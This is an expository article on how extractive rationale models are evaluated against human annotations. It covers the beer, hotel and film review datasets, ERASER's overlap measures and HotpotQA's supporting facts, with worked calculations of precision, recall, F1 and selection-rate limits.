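# Benchmarks for extractive rationales: HotpotQA, the sentiment datasets, ERASER and what agreement with human annotations measures

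## What extractive rationales are and how agreement is scored

An extractive rationale is a part of an input text that a model presents as the support for its output, which may be a label, such as the star rating of a review, or the answer to a question. An abstractive explanation, by contrast, is new text that a model writes. Neural networks don't show what their predictions are based on, and rationales are one attempt to address this. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, give the example of someone who has to check how a program has classified a large collection of documents. That person wouldn't have time to read every document in full, but might have time to read a few words from each.

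A rationale is specific to one label, so a text with several labels has several rationales. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) gives the example of a short beer review with five stars for look and four for smell. The rationale for the look rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A later remark about caramel in the aroma would belong in the rationale for smell, not look.

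For questions, the supporting text can lie in more than one place. HotpotQA is a dataset of questions that paid online workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives this example: which team does the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic play for? One paragraph describes the tournament, a college basketball event, and names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player. The other describes Hield as a player for the Sacramento Kings. Someone who knew nothing about basketball would need text from both paragraphs to answer. The rationale consists of the sentences in the first paragraph that introduce the tournament and name its most valuable player, and the sentence in the second that gives Hield's team. Yang and colleagues call these sentences supporting facts.

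The human rationale is the words or sentences that annotators mark as supporting text. Agreement is the overlap between a model's rationale and the human one. It is the usual score for rationale systems, though these systems produce rationales in two quite different ways.

### Selecting first or scoring afterwards

A select-then-predict model has two networks. A generator picks words from the input, and a predictor receives only those words and outputs the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call the attraction of this design a "certification of exclusion", meaning that text the generator leaves out cannot contribute to the predictor's output.

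The alternative is to run an ordinary classifier on the whole text and then give each word an importance score. The scores can come from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if the numbers that represent a word shifted slightly. They can also come from LIME, a 2016 method that runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results, or from attention weights, which some networks already use to set how much each word's representation counts in a combined one. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, call these methods "soft" and select-then-predict models "hard". In a soft method, the classifier has access to every word, including those with scores near zero, and the scores may misstate which words mattered. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, give this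 as their reason for preferring select-then-predict models over the more popular scoring tools.

### The design of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola

Most select-then-predict models descend from the one that Lei and colleagues built in 2016. Its input is a sequence of words x_1 to x_l. The generator, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, computes the probability that each word belongs in the rationale. It then samples a mask z from these probabilities, where z_t = 1 keeps word t and z_t = 0 drops it. In one version the draws are independent, and in another each depends on the earlier ones. The predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, takes the kept words and outputs a rating between 0 and 1.

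Training pushes on the two networks with a cost that has two parts. The prediction loss is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the rating that the reviewer gave. The penalty on the mask is

λ1‖z‖ + λ2 Σ|z_t − z_(t−1)|

where ‖z‖ is the number of kept words, and the sum counts the places where the selection starts or stops. The constants λ1 and λ2 set how much length and fragmentation cost. Without a penalty, as Bastings and colleagues point out, nothing prevents the generator from selecting the entire text, which would turn the model back into an ordinary classifier.

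If ten kept words form one phrase in the middle of a review, the selection starts once and stops once, so the penalty is 10λ1 + 2λ2. If the ten words are isolated, the selection starts and stops ten times, so the penalty is 10λ1 + 20λ2. Lei and colleagues set λ2 to twice λ1 on the beer reviews, which makes the penalty 14λ1 for the phrase and 50λ1 for the isolated words. At λ1 = 0.0003, the middle of the range they tried, these penalties are 0.0042 and 0.015. Their best network had a mean squared error of 0.0087 when it could use full reviews. The penalty for isolated words is larger than that error, so it pushes the generator strongly towards selecting phrases.

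The networks learn together by minimising the average loss over the masks that the generator might draw. A text of l words has 2^l possible masks, and the beer reviews average about 145 words, so computing this average exactly is infeasible. Lei and colleagues sample a few masks per review and use REINFORCE, which makes masks that led to a low loss more probable, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Bastings and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no draws with a random variable that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also fall in between, which lets ordinary gradient training work.

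They also changed the penalty so that training steers the model towards a selection rate (the share of the text it keeps) that the researcher fixes in advance. This has become common. Liu and colleagues penalise the distance between the selection rate and a target s, and keep the term for broken spans. Dai and Goebel set a target of about 10 per cent for film reviews. The length of a model's rationale is therefore largely a setting that somebody chose, which matters a good deal for scoring.

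The model learns only from reviews and their ratings, without human rationales, and the generator is rewarded for any short selection from which the predictor can recover the rating. Accurate predictions therefore do not show that a person would recognise the selection as support. Liu and colleagues show a beer review, which they say is cherry-picked, for which such a model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance with a single full stop as its entire rationale. To find out what the generator has learned to select, researchers need texts in which people have separately marked the relevant passages. Lei and colleagues had about a thousand such reviews, out of some 1.5 million, and kept them for testing.

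Other researchers train models on human rationales. DeYoung and colleagues provide these rationales with their training data and test a variant of the Lei model that learns from them. A high agreement score for such a model partly shows that it has learned to imitate annotators, as it was trained to do.

### Measuring the overlap

The basic measures count tokens, the words and punctuation marks into which a program splits a text. Token precision is the share of the model's selection that lies inside the human rationale. Token recall is the share of the human rationale that the model selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of tokens in both selections by the number in at least one of them.

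Suppose people mark a span of 20 words, the model selects a span of 10, and 8 words overlap. Precision is 8/10 = 0.80 and recall is 8/20 = 0.40, so F1 is 0.53. The two spans together cover 10 + 20 − 8 = 22 words, which gives an IoU of 8/22 = 0.36.

DeYoung and colleagues add a threshold, an idea they took from computer vision, where researchers use it to judge whether a program has located an object in a picture. A selected span counts as a match if its IoU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and the score called IoU F1 is the F1 of these matches. The selection in the example, at 0.36, counts as a complete miss, even though four fifths of its words are words that people marked. Here it is beside three other possible selections, all against the same 20-word human span:

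| Model selects | Words in common | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 | no |
| 10 words | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | no |
| 20 words | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | yes |
| 30 words | 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | yes |

The ten-word selection fails even though it lies wholly inside the marked span, while the thirty-word selection passes with ten irrelevant words in it. A model that selects few words can therefore score poorly on this measure whichever words it picks. The gap between the measures can be very wide in practice. On film reviews, a Lei-style model that DeYoung and colleagues trained without human rationales had a token F1 of 0.322 and an IoU F1 of 0.012.

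The threshold is still in use. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Disagreeing Rationales* that work on explainable hate speech detection commonly follows the ERASER measures. They count the fixed threshold among the drawbacks of IoU F1 and token F1. They add that both measures compare tokens rather than meanings, so a model gets no credit for selecting a different word with the same sense.

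Precision alone is easy to inflate, since a model can score 1.00 by selecting one word per review that it is likely to get right. Lei and colleagues report only precision, but they give the share of text selected beside each figure and compare models at similar shares. Recall would have meant little for them because the annotators marked whole sentences, while the model selects phrases. HotpotQA avoids this mismatch by having both annotators and models select whole sentences. Yang and colleagues compute F1 over the two sets of sentences, along with the share of questions for which the sets match exactly.

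All these measures also treat unmarked text as if it were not evidence. Annotators who stop once they have marked enough to justify the label leave good evidence unmarked, and a model that selects it loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat recall as a direct measure of completeness only where annotation was exhaustive, meaning that annotators had marked all the supporting text.

Importance scores rank words without selecting any, so their agreement with human annotations has to be measured differently. One can keep only the top-ranked words, but the result then depends partly on the cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the need to choose one. To compute it, one moves the cut-off down the ranking, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose people marked two words in a five-word text, and the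 scores rank those words first and third. Precision is 1.00 when the cut-off reaches the first marked word and 0.67 when it reaches the second, and the area (by the usual step rule) is the average of these, 0.83. If the two marked words ranked first and second, the area would be 1.00.

An AUPRC should be judged against the share of the text that people marked, because random scores get roughly that value. In the tests by DeYoung and colleagues, random scores reached 0.014 on long medical articles and 0.594 on short common-sense questions, where LIME reached 0.544. An AUPRC of 0.55 would therefore be far above chance on the medical articles but below chance on the questions. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing methods that produce importance scores, uses the same set of measures, IoU F1, token F1 and AUPRC, to assess plausibility.

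### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring agreement with human rationales, assuming that people are convinced by the text other people have marked.

Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale shows what the model relied on. Researchers test it by experimenting on the model itself, for instance by deleting the rationale from the input and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.

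These definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who note in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to write its own. Its explanations may well be convincing, but nothing ties them to how the system made its prediction. They also warn against accepting that a design is faithful because its maker says so. DeYoung and colleagues, however, treat select-then-predict models as faithful by construction and report only agreement for them. This is reasonable for the predictor, but the generator has processed the whole text, and its choice of words can depend on passages it leaves out.

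In a contrasting case from Dai and Goebel, a model trained on biased data predicts cancer from a radiology report because of the hospital's name, and it selects that name as its rationale. A doctor would have marked symptoms, so agreement is zero. Yet the rationale is accurate, and it is useful because a reader who sees it knows not to trust the prediction. Dai and Goebel conclude that agreement may be of some use but is not an objective metric, and they judge models by how well they predict from a limited share of the input. The full stop in the beer review is a problem for that proposal, because the predictor used it and predicted correctly, yet a reader could learn nothing about the beer from it. That rationale would also have zero agreement, and would deserve the low score.

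Many researchers nonetheless treat overlap with annotators as a goal in itself. Yang and colleagues describe comparing predicted and marked supporting facts as a test of a model's explainability, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) presents agreement with human rationales as making explanations more useful. Whether they are right depends on whether a high score is evidence that the model bases its predictions on the text it shows, that the text helps readers, or only that the model selects what a particular group of annotators marked.

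## The sentiment datasets: beer, hotel and film reviews

Rationales for the beer reviews are scored against the judgement of two annotators with a good knowledge of beer. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012) hired them for a project unrelated to rationales, described in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*. The researchers had collected 1,586,259 reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people describe beers and rate them for look, smell, taste, feel and overall quality. They were building a program to identify which of these aspects each sentence discusses, and they needed labelled sentences to test it on.

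McAuley and colleagues first recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who labelled 9,245 sentences from 1,000 reviews. These labels matched McAuley's own only about 30 per cent of the time, and Cohen's kappa was 0.11. Kappa corrects the observed agreement between two annotators, p, for the agreement expected by chance, c. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), so guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The two published figures imply a c of about 21 per cent, roughly the rate expected from guessing among five aspects. McAuley and colleagues then recruited two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. They independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews, which took about 40 hours, and their kappa was 0.93.

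### What the beer labels record

These labels are reliable, but they record which aspect a sentence is about, not whether it gives a reason for the rating. Lei and colleagues used them as human rationales for 994 reviews, so the reference for the look rating is every sentence about look. In one review that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the human rationale for a positive look rating is "pours a rather crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head". "Crisp" may be praise, but the rest is neutral description, and many drinkers would count a thin head (foam) against the beer. A model that selects only "yellow", or even "with a", from this sentence still has perfect precision.

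This arrangement has advantages. Lei and colleagues chose the beer reviews because they wanted a task with little ambiguity about the right answer, and I think a kappa of 0.93 fits that description. Annotators who had to decide which words justify four stars would probably have agreed less. The two experts also labelled every sentence, so recall is the share of all the text about an aspect that the model selected, including neutral words.

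McAuley and colleagues describe a single aspect label per sentence, while Lei and colleagues write that a sentence can have one or several, and it is unclear which is correct. If each sentence has only one label, a sentence that praises both the colour and the smell counts as evidence for one aspect, and selecting it for the other counts as an error.

The annotated reviews are also overwhelmingly favourable. Lei and colleagues predicted the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, but most later researchers predict a class. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018), for example, treats ratings of 0.4 or less as negative and 0.6 or more as positive. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, 923 of the 936 annotated reviews for appearance are positive and 13 are negative. A score on this dataset therefore shows almost nothing about whether a model can find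 the reasons for a bad rating.

### Ratings that rise and fall together

People who like the look of a beer tend to like the taste as well. Lei and colleagues found an average correlation of 63.5 per cent between pairs of beer ratings, with a maximum of 79.1 per cent between taste and the overall rating. For pub reviews from the same website, McAuley and colleagues found an average of only 29 per cent, with some ratings, such as price and food, moving in opposite directions. The high correlation between beer ratings is a problem for a model that learns from ratings alone, because it can predict the look rating fairly well by selecting praise for the smell, which the annotations count as wrong.

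Lei and colleagues dealt with this by filtering the training data. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four. They then selected reviews, starting with those for which the regression was furthest off, and stopped when the correlation within the selected set rose sharply. Suppose the regression predicts four stars for look. A review that gives look two stars is useful because only the text about look can explain the low rating, while a review that gives it four is of little use because praise for any aspect would have led to the same prediction.

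The filter left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, about one in eighteen of the original collection. Taste still had a correlation above 50 per cent with the overall rating after filtering, so Lei and colleagues dropped it. Papers on rationales therefore report results for appearance, aroma and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), but not taste.

Some later researchers have gone back to the unfiltered reviews because they are harder. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, quote scores for Lei and colleagues' basic select-then-predict model trained on correlated data. Its F1 on appearance is 23.6, 42.0 and 30.5 when it selects 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the text. Liu and colleagues, who trained the same kind of model on the filtered reviews, got 48.8, 72.1 and 65.7. The scores on correlated data are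 also lower for aroma and palate at all three selection rates. Different teams produced these numbers, so part of the gap may come from how they trained their models. But the gap is consistent with a more direct test by Yuan and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on text about appearance could also predict aroma and palate ratings well from the text about those aspects.

The filter deliberately selects unusual reviews, in which the reviewer's ratings disagree with each other. Anyone who trains one of these models on a new set of reviews will have ordinary, correlated ratings unless they apply the same filter, so the lower scores are a better guide to how well the model will do.

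Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, try to break the correlation by editing reviews instead of discarding them. For example, a review labeled positive for smell might read "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." If the model selects the sentence about smell, the program replaces it with a sentence that the model selected from a negative review, such as one about a terrible smell, and changes the label to negative. Praise for the taste now appears under both labels and no longer helps to predict either. The model's early selections are often wrong, and so are many of the resulting edits. Plyler and Chi therefore train a new model on the edited data, use it to edit the original reviews again, and repeat the process until the selections stabilize.

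Their models select one whole sentence per review. For aroma, precision rose from 56.0 per cent for the basic model to 93.6 per cent after the repeated edits. The results for the other aspects are much less tidy. On appearance, the basic model averaged 47.5 per cent over three runs with a standard deviation of 21.3, and the edited data raised the average to 66.6 with a standard deviation of 17.5. On palate the final average was 37.6, with a standard deviation of 21.0. Whether a model settles on the right aspect seems to depend a good deal on luck. (Plyler and Chi call this dataset RateBeer, after another website that McAuley and colleagues collected reviews from, but the thousand English reviews with labels are from BeerAdvocate.)

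### Precision in the original experiment

On the filtered data, Lei and colleagues reported a precision of 96.3 per cent for appearance, 95.1 for aroma and 80.2 for palate. Their model selected 14 per cent of the text for appearance and 7 per cent for each of the other two. They compared it with two alternatives that selected about as much text. Selecting the words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary network gave a precision of 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 per cent. Selecting the words and word pairs with the highest weights in a support vector machine, a simple linear classifier, gave 38.3, 21.6 and 24.9 per cent.

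Picking words at random would give a precision equal to the share of the text that the annotators marked, which is 18.5 per cent for appearance, 15.6 for aroma and 12.4 for palate in the version that Liu and colleagues use. The linear classifier is therefore not far above chance on aroma, while the select-then-predict model is very far above it on every aspect. The model learned to find the sentences about one aspect from ratings alone, which is impressive. But because of how the annotators labelled the sentences, the result can't show that the model picked the words within them that explain the rating.

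### How the selection rate drives F1

Most later papers report F1, and the selection rate limits how high F1 can go.

The limit is easy to work out. Let S be the share of the text that the model selects, g the share that the annotators marked, and o the share that is in both. Precision P is o/S and recall R is o/g. It follows that P·S = R·g, since both equal o, and so

g = P·S/R

One can therefore calculate the marked share from any paper that reports precision, recall and the selection rate over the whole test set. For appearance, the results at Liu and colleagues' lowest selection rate give 69.3 × 10.1/37.6, or about 18.6 per cent, and those at the other two rates give 18.5. For palate, all three give 12.4. These values match the shares Liu and colleagues list in their description of the data.

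F1 in the same terms is 2o/(S + g). The overlap can't be larger than the selection or larger than the marked text, so the highest possible F1 is

2·min(S, g)/(S + g)

Random selection gives an overlap of about S·g, and so an F1 of about 2·S·g/(S + g). The table compares the scores of the basic model from Liu and colleagues with these two values, which are calculated, not taken from the paper. All figures are percentages.

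| Aspect | Selected | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 | F1 of random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 10.1 | 69.3 | 37.6 | 48.8 | 71 | 13 |
| Appearance | 19.8 | 69.8 | 74.6 | 72.1 | 97 | 19 |
| Appearance | 30.4 | 52.9 | 86.7 | 65.7 | 76 | 23 |
| Aroma | 10.0 | 81.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 78 | 12 |
| Aroma | 20.7 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 86 | 18 |
| Aroma | 30.7 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 52.0 | 67 | 21 |
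| Palate | 9.3 | 68.6 | 51.3 | 58.7 | 86 | 11 |
| Palate | 20.1 | 47.6 | 77.0 | 58.8 | 76 | 15 |
| Palate | 30.1 | 29.3 | 71.0 | 41.5 | 58 | 18 |

On appearance, F1 rises by 23 points between the first row and the second because the model now selects about as many words as the annotators marked, which allows recall to rise. Precision barely changes, so the model is no better at choosing words. F1 falls again between 20 and 30 per cent, because at least a third of the selection must now lie outside the marked text. On aroma, the highest possible F1 rises between 10 and 20 per cent, but the model's score drops by 14 points, so it did choose words less well.

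Dividing each score by the highest possible one doesn't give a reliable ranking of models either. When the selection is shorter than the marked text, the ratio is just precision, and when it is longer, the ratio is just recall, which a model can push to 100 per cent by selecting everything. It is better to compare models only at the same selection rate and on the same aspect, because an F1 of 60 can be poor or excellent depending on both.

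There is also reason to expect models to fall short on recall. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words that annotators had marked with random words from the same review, then gave the result to a trained predictor. Predictions improved as the share of marked words rose, but more slowly above about 60 per cent. If a review has two phrases that praise the smell, either one is enough to predict the rating, so adding the second to the selection helps little. The usual training objective, which maximises the information that the selection carries about the label (the MMI of the title), therefore does little to reward covering everything the annotators marked.

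### Scores in 2025

The best results from 2025 are well above those of the basic model, at least on two of the aspects. At a selection rate of about 20 per cent, the F1 scores are as follows, with the highest possible values again from arithmetic:

| Model | Training reviews | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, from Liu and colleagues | filtered | 72.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
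| FR with A2I, from Liu and colleagues | filtered | 82.7 | 71.2 | 53.7 |
| PLMR, from Yuan and colleagues | correlated | 89.0 | 81.9 | 55.8 |
| Highest possible F1 | | 96 | 88 | 77 |

FR is an earlier design in which the generator and the predictor share one network for reading text. Liu and colleagues add a method called A2I to address the full-stop problem. Suppose the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. A third network, the attacker, is trained to select text that makes the predictor output the wrong label, and a full stop from a negative review is enough to do this. The predictor is then trained to assign equal probability to both labels for whatever the attacker selected, so the full stop no longer indicates a positive review and the generator has to select something else. If the predictor relies on actual praise, the attack is harder because negative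 reviews contain less praise.

PLMR, the method of Yuan and colleagues, is notable for using BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on a large amount of text. In the usual design, BERT is worse at finding evidence than a small recurrent network, even though its pre-training would be expected to help. On aroma, Yuan and colleagues report an F1 of 44.9 for the basic model with a small recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. On appearance, at a selection rate of 10 per cent, Liu and colleagues list 20.0 for the basic model with BERT and only 33.6 for their own best version.

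Yuan and colleagues argue that BERT mixes information between words at each of its twelve layers. By the last layer, the numbers that represent different words are so similar that a generator choosing among them can hardly distinguish a full stop from an adjective. They measured how much the representations vary within a sentence and found a sharp drop at the end of the network. PLMR therefore gradually discards unpromising words before making its selection after the seventh layer, and uses the remaining layers for prediction. Training also penalises the predictor for doing worse with the rationale than with the full text. The gain in F1 supports their explanation, though the design changes several things at once.

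These scores are less reliable than their precision implies. At a selection rate of about 10 per cent, PLMR scores 56.8 on appearance in one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons and 70.0 in another, apparently because each comparison uses the settings of the earlier work it is testing against. Papers also report different BERT scores for the basic model. Liu and colleagues give 20.0 for appearance and Yuan and colleagues give 25.2, although both credit the same 2023 paper.

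Liu and colleagues also ran all their experiments on text with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. They argue that an improvement across twelve combinations of dataset and selection rate is unlikely to be an accident. This is a reasonable argument that A2I helps, but it doesn't establish by how much. *Breaking Free from MMI*, which has the same first author, averages results over five seeds at a selection rate of about 15 per cent. The basic model's F1 on aroma is 65.8 with a standard deviation of 10.4, so a single run can easily be ten points from the average. In that paper A2I improves on the basic model by 0.6 points on appearance and 1.8 on aroma. With one seed, the improvements on these two aspects ranged from 2.9 to 9.0 points. I trust the smaller figures more, though this is not a strict replication because the selection rates differ.

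The basic model seems to have got worse over the years. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports that it has a precision of 75.0 per cent on appearance when it selects 14.7 per cent of the text. In 2016, Lei and colleagues reported 96.3 per cent when it selected 14 per cent. They used a different recurrent network and predicted graded ratings, which carry more information than two classes, and either difference might explain the gap. A new method that beats the recent version may therefore not beat the original.

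### The comparison with Llama

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare their method with Llama-3.1-8B-instruct, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. In one test, they prompt the model with two example reviews and their rationales. In another, they fine-tune it on the labels without rationales. They set no selection rate because, they argue, language models are bad at counting.

The fine-tuned Llama's F1 was 60.2 on appearance, 59.8 on aroma and 50.4 on palate. A2I's best scores with about 10 per cent of the text selected were 57.8, 66.9 and 62.6, so Llama was slightly ahead on appearance and behind on the other two aspects. A2I reached 82.7 on appearance at 20 per cent, but only the comparison at 10 per cent is fair, because the formula above shows that Llama selected only about 10 per cent of the text on appearance (46.2 × 18.5/86.3). With selections that short, it could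 not have scored above 70.

With two examples in the prompt, Llama's F1 was only 15.7 on appearance, and its precision of 15.4 per cent was lower than random selection would give. This may be because it chose evidence about the wrong aspect. Asked about one beer's appearance, it quoted the reviewer's praise for the "nice bitter dry aftertaste" and the verdict that this was a good beer overall. Both are good reasons to call the review positive, but the dataset counts only evidence about the aspect in question. On the hotel reviews the same kind of prompt gave scores between 41.1 and 51.6, about level with the specialised models, so the beer result doesn't show that Llama can't extract evidence. Results for a model of this size are also weak evidence about the far larger ones now in use.

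### HotelReview

The hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor. Bao and colleagues had annotators mark rationales in 200 reviews for each of three aspects: location, cleanliness and service. They collected these annotations to train classifiers from very few labelled examples, but researchers who needed a second benchmark beside the beer reviews later used the annotated reviews as test sets.

HotelReview is in some ways the better test, because the annotators marked support for a label instead of sorting sentences by topic, and about half the reviews for each aspect are negative. They marked 8.5 per cent of the text for location, 11.5 for service and 8.9 for cleanliness. But 200 reviews is a small test set, and Bao and colleagues did not design it as a standard of correctness.

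Bao and colleagues had evidence that human rationales are not the best guide to where a model should direct its attention. They trained one model on a large number of hotel reviews, then used its attention weights to guide a second model that had only a small part of the data. The second model reached an average accuracy of 89.98 per cent over the three aspects, against 85.22 per cent for a model guided by human rationales. The comparison is uneven, because the weights carry over what the first model learned from many more labels. But Bao and colleagues also note that human rationales are all-or-nothing, vary between annotators and take no account of how a particular model works. Their own system uses beer reviews to learn how to translate human rationales into attention weights.

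Agreement on HotelReview is low. In the results that Liu and colleagues list, the basic model has an F1 of 47.1 on location, 33.5 on service and 31.6 on cleanliness, and their best versions reach 57.3, 47.7 and 39.4. The selection rate is close to the marked share and would allow scores above 90, so it doesn't explain the low agreement. The models still predict the label correctly for well over 90 per cent of reviews. On cleanliness, the basic model is right 96 per cent of the time, although annotators marked only 29 per cent of the words it selects. These scores don't show whether it is picking up general satisfaction with the hotel, as models do with the beer reviews, or has found sound evidence that the annotators missed.

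The service results also show how much a reported gain can depend on the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that A2I raises F1 from 33.5 to 47.1, but they took the 33.5 from an earlier paper. *Breaking Free from MMI* reports 46.8 for the basic model and 47.1 for A2I, using five seeds and a somewhat higher selection rate.

### Film reviews and their two annotations

The film reviews are the oldest of the three datasets, and their rationales also began as training material. Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko introduced the rationales in 2007, in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They proposed that annotators who had just labelled a review positive or negative could mark their reasons with a little extra effort, and that a classifier could then learn from fewer reviews. According to Bao and colleagues, Zaidan and his co-authors assumed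 that a classifier should become less confident when the rationale is missing from the text, and showed that this assumption helps to train linear models. ERASER uses the same idea as a test in its comprehensiveness measure, which is the fall in a model's confidence when the rationale is removed.

A few good reasons per review are enough for training. Annotators were instructed to highlight enough words and phrases to make a convincing case for or against seeing the film. They did not have to mark everything, and they could skim passages such as plot summaries. This was a sensible use of their time, but it left a lot of evidence unmarked.

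DeYoung and colleagues therefore commissioned a second, exhaustive annotation when they included the film reviews in ERASER. In the validation data, the original annotators marked 7.45 per cent of the text, while the exhaustive annotation covers 19.1 per cent. The change in instructions helps explain the gap, but may not account for all of it, because different people did the marking.

The choice of annotation has a large effect on recall. A model that selects exactly what the original annotators would have marked has 100 per cent recall against their annotation. Against the exhaustive one, its recall is at most 7.45/19.1, or 39 per cent, and its F1 can't exceed 56. A model that selects all the evidence has perfect recall on either annotation, but its precision against the original marks is only 39 per cent. The training reviews keep the original marks, while the test reviews have the exhaustive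 ones. A model that learns from human rationales can therefore lose recall in the test because it selects only as much evidence as the original annotators did.

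## HotpotQA and whether its questions need the marked sentences

A model can answer many of HotpotQA's questions from only part of the text that people marked. The film reviews have the opposite problem, because their first annotators left much of the evidence unmarked. Yang and colleagues intended HotpotQA's 112,779 questions to need text from two Wikipedia paragraphs. If a question does need both, a model that answers it correctly has probably used both, and agreement with the marked sentences is some evidence of how it reached the answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence if one paragraph is enough.

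### How workers wrote the questions

Yang and colleagues recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk. In pilot studies, workers could not think of a sensible question for most arbitrary sets of paragraphs, so the researchers found connected paragraphs by following the links between the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. A worker who sees a paragraph about Radiohead and another about Thom Yorke can ask when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader has to work out that this is Yorke and then find his birthday. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity, and questions of this kind are bridge questions.

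Comparison questions are about two things from the same category, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Yang and colleagues drew these pairs from 42 lists of similar entities. They asked for some yes-or-no questions because these are harder to answer from only one of the two paragraphs. A reader can tell which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK from the paragraph about Iron Maiden alone, but needs both paragraphs to tell whether the bands are from the same country. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) reports that 80 per cent of the questions are bridge questions and 20 per cent are comparisons.

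Workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, so these supporting facts record the reasoning that the question's writer had in mind. Workers didn't see the other paragraphs later given to models, so they couldn't check whether those paragraphs contained a second plausible answer. Their bonuses depended on how many questions they wrote or how fast they wrote them, which gave them little reason to check their work.

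Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the development and test sets. They sampled questions from the most productive workers, and if a worker's sample mostly needed only one paragraph, they moved all that worker's questions into the training data. They then trained a model on the rest and moved the questions it answered correctly with high confidence into the training data too. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, come from what remained. When they read 100 of these questions, they judged that 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer.

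HotpotQA tests models in two settings. In the distractor setting, a model gets the two original paragraphs and eight distractors, which are paragraphs that a search program retrieved because they share distinctive words with the question. In the full-Wikipedia setting, it must find the evidence in the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles. The answers to the test questions are not public. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) explains that researchers submit a model to a leaderboard to get its test score, so studies that need to examine or alter the paragraphs use the development set.

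### A bridge question in full

One question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. The two paragraphs have eight sentences between them, of which the worker marked five:

| Sentence | Content | Marked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Return to Olympus* is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun | yes |
| 2 | It came out after the band had split and its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died in 1990 | yes |
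| 3 | Stone Gossard compiled the songs and released the album on his label | no |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone was a rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987 | yes |
| 5 | The band was active from 1987 to 1990 | no |
| 6 | Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped the band rise to the top of the Seattle music scene | yes |
| 7 | Wood died days before the planned release of the band's first album, "Apple" | yes |
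| 8 | The album came out a few months later | no |

The intended reasoning starts in the second paragraph. Sentence 7 identifies the member who died as Wood, and sentence 6 gives his full name. Sentence 2 connects Andrew Wood to an earlier band, and sentence 1 names it. Sentence 4 is marked, but the reasoning doesn't depend on where or when Mother Love Bone formed.

The first paragraph alone is also nearly enough to answer the question. It mentions a singer who was later in Mother Love Bone and died, and it names his earlier band. Someone who read only sentences 1 and 2 would correctly answer "Malfunkshun", although they could not check the detail about "Apple".

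### The three scores

HotpotQA has three scores: an F1 over words for the answer, an F1 over sentences for the supporting facts, and a joint score. If a model selects only sentences 1 and 2 for the question above, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/5 and its supporting-fact F1 is 0.57.

For the joint score, one multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls, and computes F1 from the products:

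P(joint) = P(answer) × P(facts)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(facts)

Suppose the model that selected sentences 1 and 2 answers "alternative rock band Malfunkshun". One of these four words is in the reference answer, so the answer's precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1. The joint precision is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, the joint recall is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the joint F1 is 0.31, which is lower than the F1 for the answer (0.40) or for the facts (0.57). An exact-match version of the joint score is 1 only if both the answer and the set of sentences are exactly right.

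On the development set, the original model of Yang and colleagues had these F1 scores, in per cent:

| Setting | Answer | Supporting facts | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | 58.28 | 66.66 | 40.86 |
| Full Wikipedia | 34.36 | 40.98 | 17.73 |

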